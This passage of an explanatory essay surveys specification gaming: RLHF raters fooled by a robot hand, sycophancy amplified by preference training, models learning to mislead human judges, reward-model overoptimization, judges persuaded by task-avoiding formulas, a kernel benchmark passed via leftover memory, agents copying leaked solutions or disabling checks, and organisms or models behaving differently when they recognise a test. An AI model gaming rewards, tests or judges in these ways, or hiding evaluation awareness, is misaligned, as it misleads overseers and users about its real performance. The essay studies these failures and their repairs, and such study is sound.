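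When a model trained on human ratings gives a bad result a high score, it has correctly imitated the raters' mistake if they would approve of the result too; otherwise, it has failed to imitate them. More ratings can improve a poor imitation, but if the raters are wrong, more of their ratings will train the model to reproduce their mistake more precisely.

### The hand in front of the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without a hand-written reward. An agent started by acting at random. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. These choices were used to train a reward model, the "reward predictor", and the agent learned to get higher scores from it. As the agent's behaviour changed, the person compared new clips, and the predictor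 was trained on those comparisons too. The researchers allowed for people choosing at random 10% of the time, so the predictor never gave either clip more than a 95% chance of being chosen.

One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The robot gathered about 70 hours of experience, so the person judged only a small sample of its behavior and the predictor scored the rest.

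OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI addressed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth. The raters made the mistake by approving the false grasp, so a predictor that learned to reward it was imitating them correctly.

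*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) instead puts camera-angle tricks in the same class as rewriting tests and tampering with rewards, because the policy interferes with the medium through which people oversee it. OpenAI's repair gives this classification some support, since it changed the picture and not the raters. But rater exploitation is the better description, because the camera recorded the scene accurately and the error arose when someone inferred a grasp from the picture.

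Christiano and colleagues also found a failure that came from the reward predictor, in a test where they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. The comparisons came from the game's real score, so no human rater had been misled. The predictor had learned only part of what mattered from early play, and the agent maximised that part. Collecting comparisons throughout training corrects this kind of error, because they eventually include an endless rally compared with a winning shot. It wouldn't have helped with the robot hand, since the raters would have kept approving of the false grasp.

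### Flattery

Language models trained on human preferences often flatter users or agree with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy. The raters are a likely source of this behavior. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's views. A reward model trained on such data will score agreement more highly, and a language model trained to raise that score will learn to agree.

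Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it in 30% of its answers. If the reward model gives 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user, the share of answers that agree becomes

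0.3e^β / (0.3e^β + 0.7),

which is 54% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 2.

Rewards usually vary within each kind of answer, and the effect of training then depends on how strongly it optimizes. Weak optimization increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average, but under strong optimization the highest scores matter most. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 10% of agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.3. At β = 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 26%, but at β = 2 it reaches 71%, because the few agreeing answers that score 3 have become much more common. A developer who compared average scores, or tested the model early in training, would wrongly conclude that training was eliminating flattery.

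Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level, a penalty on agreeing answers. In the first example the penalty would be 1, just enough to cancel the advantage. To apply it, developers would have to know which prompts contain a false belief, since the model should agree with true ones. The analysis also implies that a model that almost never agrees with a particular mistake is fairly safe at moderate β, because this kind of training needs some agreeing answers to amplify.

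In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

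OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive. It finished the release on April 25, changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied on the same sort of approval as the new reward.

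A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up because they believed something false in it, or only because they enjoyed reading it. In the first case the user misjudged the answer, but in the second the rating was honest and OpenAI was wrong to treat enjoyment as evidence of quality. The second case resembles an objective loophole, because the fix is to reward something else. In its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would make such a change by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help less when users stayed satisfied because they never discovered that an answer was wrong.

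### More convincing without being more correct

Deception is easier to measure than flattery when the answers can be checked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separately measured whether an answer was correct, whether people thought it was correct, and the reward the model received in training.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people judged the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had been trained with reinforcement learning.

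For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on ratings of arguments about this kind of question. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train one for programs. They had noticed that people judging a program usually wrote two or three simple tests for it, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

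| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems it could solve don't distort the results. With the second reward model, people's judgments ended up less accurate than random guessing.

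The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the starting models sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through an argument. The trained models' faulty programs were also harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One passed every test that its judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

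The judges used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort on their part doesn't explain the result. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

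A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, so people with three minutes had to rely heavily on the argument. People with time to check would probably make fewer errors, but the three-minute limit can't explain the change, because it was the same before and after training.

In the question tasks, the model learned arguments that exploited the reward models, and the same arguments then misled human judges. The programming result is more surprising because the reward came from neither people nor a model imitating them. The model exploited a loophole in two automatic tests, and people were misled by the results because they checked programs in much the same way. A model can therefore become better at deceiving people without being trained on their approval.

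### Where true quality peaks

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier tracked how quality changes during optimization. Using human raters would have required a very large number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

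They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of

log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting model).

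For best-of-n this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. (Logarithms here are natural.) With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constant α represents the benefit of optimization and β the damage. Both depend on the proxy and the method. (This β is unrelated to the β that stood for the strength of optimization in the flattery example.) Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

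The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers makes the chosen one worse on average, and at d = 5 the gain is back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The gain therefore peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72 and the gain there is 1.36. The gain falls to zero at d = 7.39, which is e times the d at the peak.

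Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.1 doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger language models, by contrast, reached their peak at nearly the same distance as smaller ones. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping early.

Random errors in the proxy can't produce the decline by themselves. If a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score 1 point above average. A higher proxy score therefore still predicts a better answer. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout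 that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a real case of such a shortcut, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which is correct. Among 100, the highest-scoring answer was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a much lower gold score. But single prompts don't follow the average curve closely. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

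In all of these experiments the error was in the imitation, because the gold model was correct by definition. An answer that fooled the gold model would have counted as a success. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up therefore leaves out cases where raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### What researchers have found since

The same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse, so developers can't rely on blocking one known shortcut.

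Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain in true score can't exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the spread of true scores, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. K limits how selective the policy can be, and M limits how much anyone knows about which answers are good. Being more selective than the data justifies brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons therefore justify choosing among roughly ten times as many answers.

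In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak closely followed the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional to that, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, a 500-fold increase, would raise the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the returns from more data clearly diminish. The judge was again a model, and the curves have not yet been tested with human preferences.

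Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the gold judge failed too. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of this gold judge, a much larger language model, then used them to train other models. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the result matched what Gao and colleagues had found, as the small judge's scores rose while the large judge's fell. Models trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring did very well with the large judge.

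They succeeded with a formula that avoided the task and persuaded the judge that this was appropriate, even though Liu and colleagues had already added instructions to guard against such answers. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge in a public benchmark, where a small model using it beat a much stronger one in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. As with the robot hand, the imitation was good but the original judge was wrong, although here that judge was a machine. This training would have looked completely successful by Gao and colleagues' measure.

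Average results can also hide gaming. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained against models that judge images of their behaviour. The robots succeeded more often as training continued, but one kind of failure also became more common. Data from the simulator confirmed both trends independently of the judge.

### When people choose the parents

In interactive evolution, a person replaces the fitness function. The program displays some candidates, the person picks favourites, and the program breeds the next set from them. In 2008, Jimmy Secretan, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues presented Picbreeder, a well-known website where visitors bred pictures and could continue from pictures others had published. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, covers applications from computer graphics and music to fitting hearing aids.

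Clear cases of rater exploitation are lacking in interactive evolution, where people choose which candidates reproduce, although it seems an obvious place to look for them. The most famous surprise from Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures, is harmless. Kenneth Stanley was breeding from a picture of an alien face when its descendants began to look like a car.

People may judge too few candidates for evolution to find one that fools them. Takagi identifies fatigue as the main problem of the method, since users tire after ten or twenty generations. Twenty generations of 15 pictures is only 300 pictures, whereas the backflipping robot practised for 70 hours while a reward predictor scored it. But GenProg, which produced the empty list, normally tried at most 400 programs, so a small number of candidates is enough when the check is easy to pass. People would have rejected an empty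 list at a glance, so fooling them presumably takes a longer search. Picbreeder's visitors could also build on each other's work, so a line of descent could continue after any one person tired of it.

The other explanation is that users can't misjudge a result when their own taste is the goal. A picture that looks like a butterfly to the person who wanted one has succeeded, whereas a robot hand that looks as if it is grasping an object may not be grasping it. This explains Picbreeder well, but not the whole field. A hearing-aid setting might sound pleasant but make speech harder to follow, and a user who chose by comfort would select it. Researchers may have missed such cases wherever they measured success by the user's satisfaction.

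Barnyard grass is a weed in rice fields. Farmers who weed by hand pull up the seedlings they recognise, so the ones that most resemble rice survive, and over many generations some populations have come to look very much like it. This example comes from biological evolution, but it shows that selection by human eyes can produce deception even when no model has been trained to imitate the judge.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. People could breed simulated robot hands while watching through a single camera, the same view OpenAI's raters had, and the simulator could record which grasps were real. If false grasps took over within a few hundred candidates, the small number of judgements would no longer explain the lack of cases. That explanation would hold if false grasps appeared only in much longer searches. Takagi also describes models that predict a user's choices to reduce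 fatigue. These would allow longer searches, but evolution could exploit the models too.

### Evolution with a machine as the judge

Evolutionary algorithms readily exploit machine judges. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images to raise the confidence of neural networks trained on labelled photographs to recognise objects. The networks identified many of the images as objects with more than 99% confidence, although people saw only static or abstract patterns. For example, they classified a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus.

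The network was trained on labels from people, but it labelled the stripes a school bus, which people wouldn't do. The stripes are typical of American school buses, and the network needed little else to assign that label. As with the reward model that favoured apologies, the search found a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data and produced that feature alone.

Some of these images used the same kind of encoding as Picbreeder, in which a small evolved network computes the colour of each point. This encoding had produced recognisable faces, animals and cars when people chose the parents, but many of its images meant nothing to people when a classifier did the choosing. Since the encoding could produce recognisable pictures, the difference is most likely due to using a classifier as the judge. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, however, because people get tired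 and can score far fewer images than a classifier.

AlphaEvolve has also exploited a machine judge. Georgiev and colleagues found that when scoring depended on calls to cheap language models, the search took advantage of the models' unreliability. This differs from the stripes because a language model can give different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a bad answer 2% of the time, at random. The chance that it accepts at least one of 200 bad answers is

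1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

A search that keeps its best-scoring candidate will therefore almost certainly keep a bad one. If the evaluator instead requires three independent acceptances, the chance of accepting a given bad answer falls to 0.02³, or 8 in a million, and the chance of accepting at least one of the 200 falls to about 0.16%.

Calling the same judge repeatedly helps only with random errors. If a phrasing misleads the judge every time, three calls will return the same wrong verdict. Using a different model as a second judge is better, but the formula that Liu and colleagues' models learned worked on judges from more than one model family.

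## Borderline cases and cases outside the four categories

Lehman and colleagues divide these failures differently. They group their stories by what surprised the experimenters, and two of their four groups involve gaming. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the experimenters asked for something other than what they wanted, and "unintended debugging" covers cases where evolution exploited an unnoticed fault in software or hardware. Unintended debugging largely matches the bug exploits category. Misspecified fitness is much broader, since it includes both Sims's falling towers, an objective loophole, and GenProg's deleted files, a case of measurement tampering.

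Krakovna and colleagues look at causes instead, and end with three problems for designers: capturing the task in a reward function, avoiding false assumptions about the environment, and preventing reward tampering. This list separates tampering from loopholes, but it groups loopholes with errors in reward models and human ratings, because all of these are failures to capture what people want.

They also count some influence over people as tampering. In their example, a system that gives traffic directions nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The users' preferences are the system's objective, so changing them resembles editing a reward function. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object changed the raters' beliefs rather than their preferences. Rater exploitation depends on a misjudgement, but a user with altered preferences may judge the result accurately,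 so the nudging fits better under tampering.

In their 2026 survey of large models, Wang and colleagues sort cases of gaming by the part of the system that the model exploits. In feature-level exploitation, the model raises its score through surface traits such as length or flattery. In representation-level exploitation, it takes shortcuts in the work itself, such as guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning for it. At the evaluator level it manipulates the judge, and at the environment level it manipulates tests, logs or sensors.

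| Mechanism | Lehman and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug exploit | Unintended debugging | False assumption about the environment | No level of its own |
| Objective loophole | Misspecified fitness function | Task not captured in the reward | Mostly representation level |
| Measurement tampering | Misspecified fitness function | Reward tampering | Environment level |
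| Rater exploitation | No separate group | Mostly task not captured in the reward | Feature or evaluator level |

The finer division of rater exploitation helps people who train language models, because a penalty on length might stop padding but would not stop messages written to sway the judge. The survey also highlights correct answers with invented reasoning. These are objective loopholes if the developers wanted honest reasoning but rewarded only the answer.

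Wang and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that exploitation escalates through the levels as models become more capable. They call environment-level exploitation "the absolute limit of optimization amplification", yet GenProg reached that level with random edits to small programs, which took access to the answer files rather than skill. More capable models may find more routes to the tests, but a weak optimizer with the right access can tamper with its environment before it has learned any subtler exploits.

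The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides cases differently, separating behaviour that a faulty training reward has reinforced from cheating on a task given to a model. These nearly match training-time and run-time gaming, and each can occur without the other. A reward model might score the word "genuinely" higher than its developers intended, so that the language model overuses the word without cheating at anything. A model can also learn to cheat from documents about cheating, even if no reward ever reinforced it. Repairing the training reward would not fix that model, and the essay suggests making models more willing to admit defeat.

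This division is separate from the four mechanisms because it concerns when gaming arises, while they concern which part of the scoring process fails. It is harder to apply to systems such as AlphaEvolve, where the score selects programs but doesn't change the language model that writes them. A cheating program may spread because it scored well, or the model may keep writing such programs because it has information about how the scoring works.

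### Simulator bug or incomplete objective

William Punch worked with physicists to find a new low-energy carbon structure similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The fitness function was the energy computed by the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The evolutionary algorithm soon found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists objected that this violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team replied that the physics model had allowed it.

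Lehman and colleagues don't give the physicists' formula, but a common type, the Buckingham potential, shows how a model that works well in normal use can fail like this. With invented numbers, the energy of two atoms at distance r might be

E(r) = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶.

The first term is repulsion and the second is attraction. At the atoms' normal spacing, r = 1, the energy is −1. At half that distance it is about 275, so the atoms push each other apart, as they should. But as the atoms get closer, the repulsion never exceeds about 163,000, while the attraction grows without limit. At r = 0.1 the energy is about −1.95 million. A simulation that moved the atoms together gradually would first have to push them over an energy barrier about 1,700 high, so physicists could use the formula for years without trouble. An evolutionary algorithm can start with the atoms at any distance, so it doesn't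 have to cross the barrier.

The case is hard to classify because the energy model was both the simulator and the fitness function, and a single change to the code would repair both. The classification depends on whether the formula was supposed to match some fact. Real carbon atoms forced onto one point would have an enormous energy, so the computed figure was false and this was a bug exploit. If the search had instead returned graphite, whose energy really is lower than a buckyball's, the figure would have been right. That would have been an objective loophole, because the physicists wanted a new structure but had asked only for low energy.

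What happened next supports this reading. The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer share a point, and the evolutionary algorithm found low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law. The change had ruled out one impossible arrangement, but the model was still wrong elsewhere. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

A case can involve a bug without being a bug exploit. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Lehman and colleagues class this as unintended debugging, and the opponents did have a bug. But the tournament scored the games correctly, since the programs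 did crash and a crash counted as a loss. A rule against very distant moves would have protected every opponent, so this looks more like an objective loophole.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tested language model agents on CVE-Bench, where the task is to attack a server through a known flaw in its software. An automatic check detects whether the attack has had an effect, such as making the server unresponsive. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data. The check correctly found the server unresponsive, but the objective didn't specify how it had to become so.

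### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves faster kernels. Kernels are small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. Language models write new versions of a kernel after seeing up to five earlier correct ones, arranged from slowest to fastest. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches that of a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Its score is how many times faster it runs than the reference.

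Sakana announced that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, but outsiders failed to reproduce the gains. The revised version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) credits a Twitter user with helping to discover that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in "a small percentage of cases". A less reassuring company statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), says "a number of cases" and adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

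Sakana attributes the exploit to a fault in the evaluation code. It doesn't describe the system as changing that code or explain the exploit step by step. Halfacree's original article, written before the correction, reports that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. The public exploit may well have been similar.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, describes how such reuse works. The reference program runs and leaves its correct answer in the processor's memory. When the kernel allocates memory for its own output, it gets the same block, which has not been cleared. If the kernel then does nothing, the block still holds the correct answer, so the kernel passes the check and appears extraordinarily fast. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*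 (2025), published six days before Sakana's paper, reports discarding one suspiciously fast result that probably arose this way.

If this is what happened at Sakana, the case is best described as a leaked answer. The kernel didn't tamper with the checking code or the stored answer, and the checker correctly compared two identical sets of numbers. More test inputs wouldn't have helped, because the reference program would have left the right answer in memory each time. The fix is to clear the memory or keep the reference answer where a kernel can't reach it. However, Sakana's account is too brief to rule out a fault that skipped the comparison altogether, which would be a bug exploit in the checker, like AlphaEvolve's exploitation of numerical tolerances.

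The tasks also had faults. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks they considered compromised. They show two kernels as examples of cheating, with speedups of about 51 and 124 times.

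Neither example depends on a wrong answer. The kernel that ran 51 times faster multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. The reference program multiplies by all the zeros, while the kernel just scales each row, as any good programmer would. In the other task, the last steps include softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list has only one number in it, so its share is always

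e^x / e^x = 1.

Nothing computed before that step affects the result, so the kernel uses 1. Both kernels do what the reference does. Their scores are misleading because the reference was wasteful or the task was pointless, but only people who expect similar gains on useful work will be disappointed. These are objective loopholes at most, and the diagonal kernel is close to the kind of ingenuity people want.

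*Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes Sakana's cheating kernels to a gap in the specification. A kernel is supposed to work for every input shape in a declared class, but the benchmark tested only some of those shapes, so a kernel could pass and then fail on the rest. Testing other shapes would catch that fault, but it wouldn't catch a kernel that found the answer in memory or make the diagonal kernel's reference program less wasteful.

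A kernel can also appear faster than it is by computing on one stream (a queue of work on a graphics processor) while the benchmark times another. The measured time is wrong, but the kernel hasn't altered the timer. This is a bug exploit if that category includes faults in the evaluator's code as well as in simulators.

### False assumptions and different repairs

Krakovna and colleagues would regard much of this sorting as secondary. They consider the bug less important than the designer's false assumption about the world, which they call a failure of abstraction. Punch's physicists assumed that no candidate would put two atoms in one place, and the kernel benchmark's designers assumed that newly allocated memory wouldn't contain the answer. Designers usually make such assumptions without realizing it. Krakovna and colleagues expect more of these assumptions as tasks become too complicated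 to think through, and they ask whether agents can be designed to correct a false assumption instead of exploiting it.

This is a good reason not to dismiss simulator bugs as curiosities. But nearly every case of gaming involves a false assumption, so finding one does little to show which part of the evaluation to fix. The physicists needed a better energy formula, the kernel benchmark needed its memory cleared, and the tic-tac-toe tournament needed another rule. None of these repairs would have helped with the other two problems.

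The argument is stronger before anyone has found the fault, when no specific repair is possible. Some defences then work against several mechanisms at once. The Stanford lab recommends comparing each kernel's speed with what the hardware could physically do. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

An Nvidia H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion of these operations a second at the precision in question, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that reports a shorter time can't have done the multiplication in that time. It may have found the answer in memory or interfered with the timing, and an engineer still has to find the cause.

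Having agents report faulty tasks would be another general defence. In ImpossibleBench, giving GPT-5 a way to ask for human help prevented most of its violations without any repair to the tests. Evolved creatures and kernels can't report a faulty task, because nothing in them represents what the designers meant. Krakovna and colleagues' question is therefore more useful in practice for language models than for most of the older systems in their examples.

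### When the answer leaks

The networks that had to tell food from poison also benefited from a leak. Ellefsen and colleagues had prevented one kind of leak by changing which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that evolution couldn't build the answers into the networks. But food and poison were still presented alternately, so the order gave each answer away. The scores were accurate, but the conclusion that the networks had learned to recognise the objects was false.

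Coding and hacking agents find leaks more actively. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguish "solution contamination", where an agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. CAISI used a language model to search its old evaluation records for both, then had people check the successful cases.

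| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for particular tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the agent has to find a secret string. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. GPT-5 obtained the string from such a page three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bugs that someone has since fixed, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software and read the fix. The models were run in different tests with different numbers of attempts, so these counts can't be used to rank them. The search for such cases may also have missed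 some.

Answers can leak even without internet access. Software projects usually record their changes in a tool called git, and a careless copy of a project can include changes made after the bug was fixed. CAISI found Claude Opus 4 looking at later changes, though never at the fix for its own task. It also found that agents had taken one Cybench string from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

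NIST's *Background* to these findings describes a larger effect at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop might have come from losing legitimate information on the site, but the result suggests that leaks can affect scores much more than CAISI's percentages indicate.

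A model can also reproduce an answer because the benchmark was in its training data. CAISI treats this as a separate problem from looking up answers online, since an agent with internet access can find answers to a benchmark published after its training ended. Blocking internet access would prevent these lookups, but the model could still reproduce answers from its training data.

None of the four mechanisms describes a copied fix well. The software works and correctly passes the tests, the agent has tampered with nothing, and no judge has made a mistake about the code. The fix might satisfy a developer who only wanted the bug gone, but the evaluator learns almost nothing about whether the agent could fix a bug that nobody had fixed before.

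Copying a leaked fix could be called an objective loophole, because the task omitted the words "without looking up the answer". Adding them might well influence a language model, as defining "your own ability" did in the chess experiment. But better scoring of the result would not help, because a copied fix is correct and would pass any fair test. Leaks differ in this way from special-casing, which a few new tests will expose.

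### When the candidate recognises the test

An evaluation can also contain cues that distinguish it from normal operation. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for space. An organism could run faster, and so copy itself faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to know how organisms become less vulnerable to frequent mutations, and improvements in copying speed would have obscured this. The system therefore paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

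Copying rates stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. The test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, and some had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs. The test therefore recorded no improvement, and the system did not remove them. In the normal environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors. A mutation that made a program halt on certain inputs was enough to prevent its removal, so the organisms did not need to understand the test.

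Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs at random, from the same distribution as the normal environment. Organisms could no longer tell the two apart, but copying rates kept improving, because some organisms had begun to perform the useful tasks only part of the time. Suppose that a mutant performs a task with probability p on each occasion. It gets through the test if it happens not to perform the task there, which has probability 1 − p, and afterwards gains the benefit a fraction p of the time. In this simplified version, its average benefit is proportional to

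p(1 − p),

which is highest when p is one half. If 100 mutants always perform the task, the test removes all of them. If they perform it half the time, about 50 survive, and those 50 then run faster on about half of all occasions.

The two tests had different faults, though Lehman and colleagues describe both rounds as one story of organisms playing dumb. Organisms could recognise the original test by its inputs. The random test gave no such cue, but Ofria wanted to remove organisms whose usual copying rate had improved, and a single trial can't establish a usual rate, so this fault is an objective loophole. Repeating the trial would make it harder to pass by luck, although a mutant that rarely performed the task could still get through. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have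 outpaced its ancestors. This left no separate test for organisms to recognise or survive by chance.

Language models can recognise a test without generations of selection. They can often infer it from the task, and sometimes they can read it in the prompt. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 evidently knew they were being evaluated, since they seem to have been looking for the scoring rules. GPT-6 Astra read in its prompt that the chess game was an evaluation of its ability, but still used the engine.

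The OpenAI agents only partly resemble Ofria's organisms. The organisms behaved harmlessly during the test and differently outside it, which is why the test failed. The agents misbehaved during their evaluation, so recognising the evaluation didn't make them look safer than they were. To show that a language model games tests as the organisms did, researchers would need to compare its behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test. If the model behaves the same both times, its awareness of the test hasn't distorted the result.

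*Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives a hypothetical example of how a model's ability to recognise tests could mislead researchers. Someone changes a model, and it then scores better on safety tests but also notices more often that it is being tested. The model may have become safer, or it may only behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, and an AI system doing the research might leave out the increase in test recognition to tell a cleaner story.

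### A fifth category

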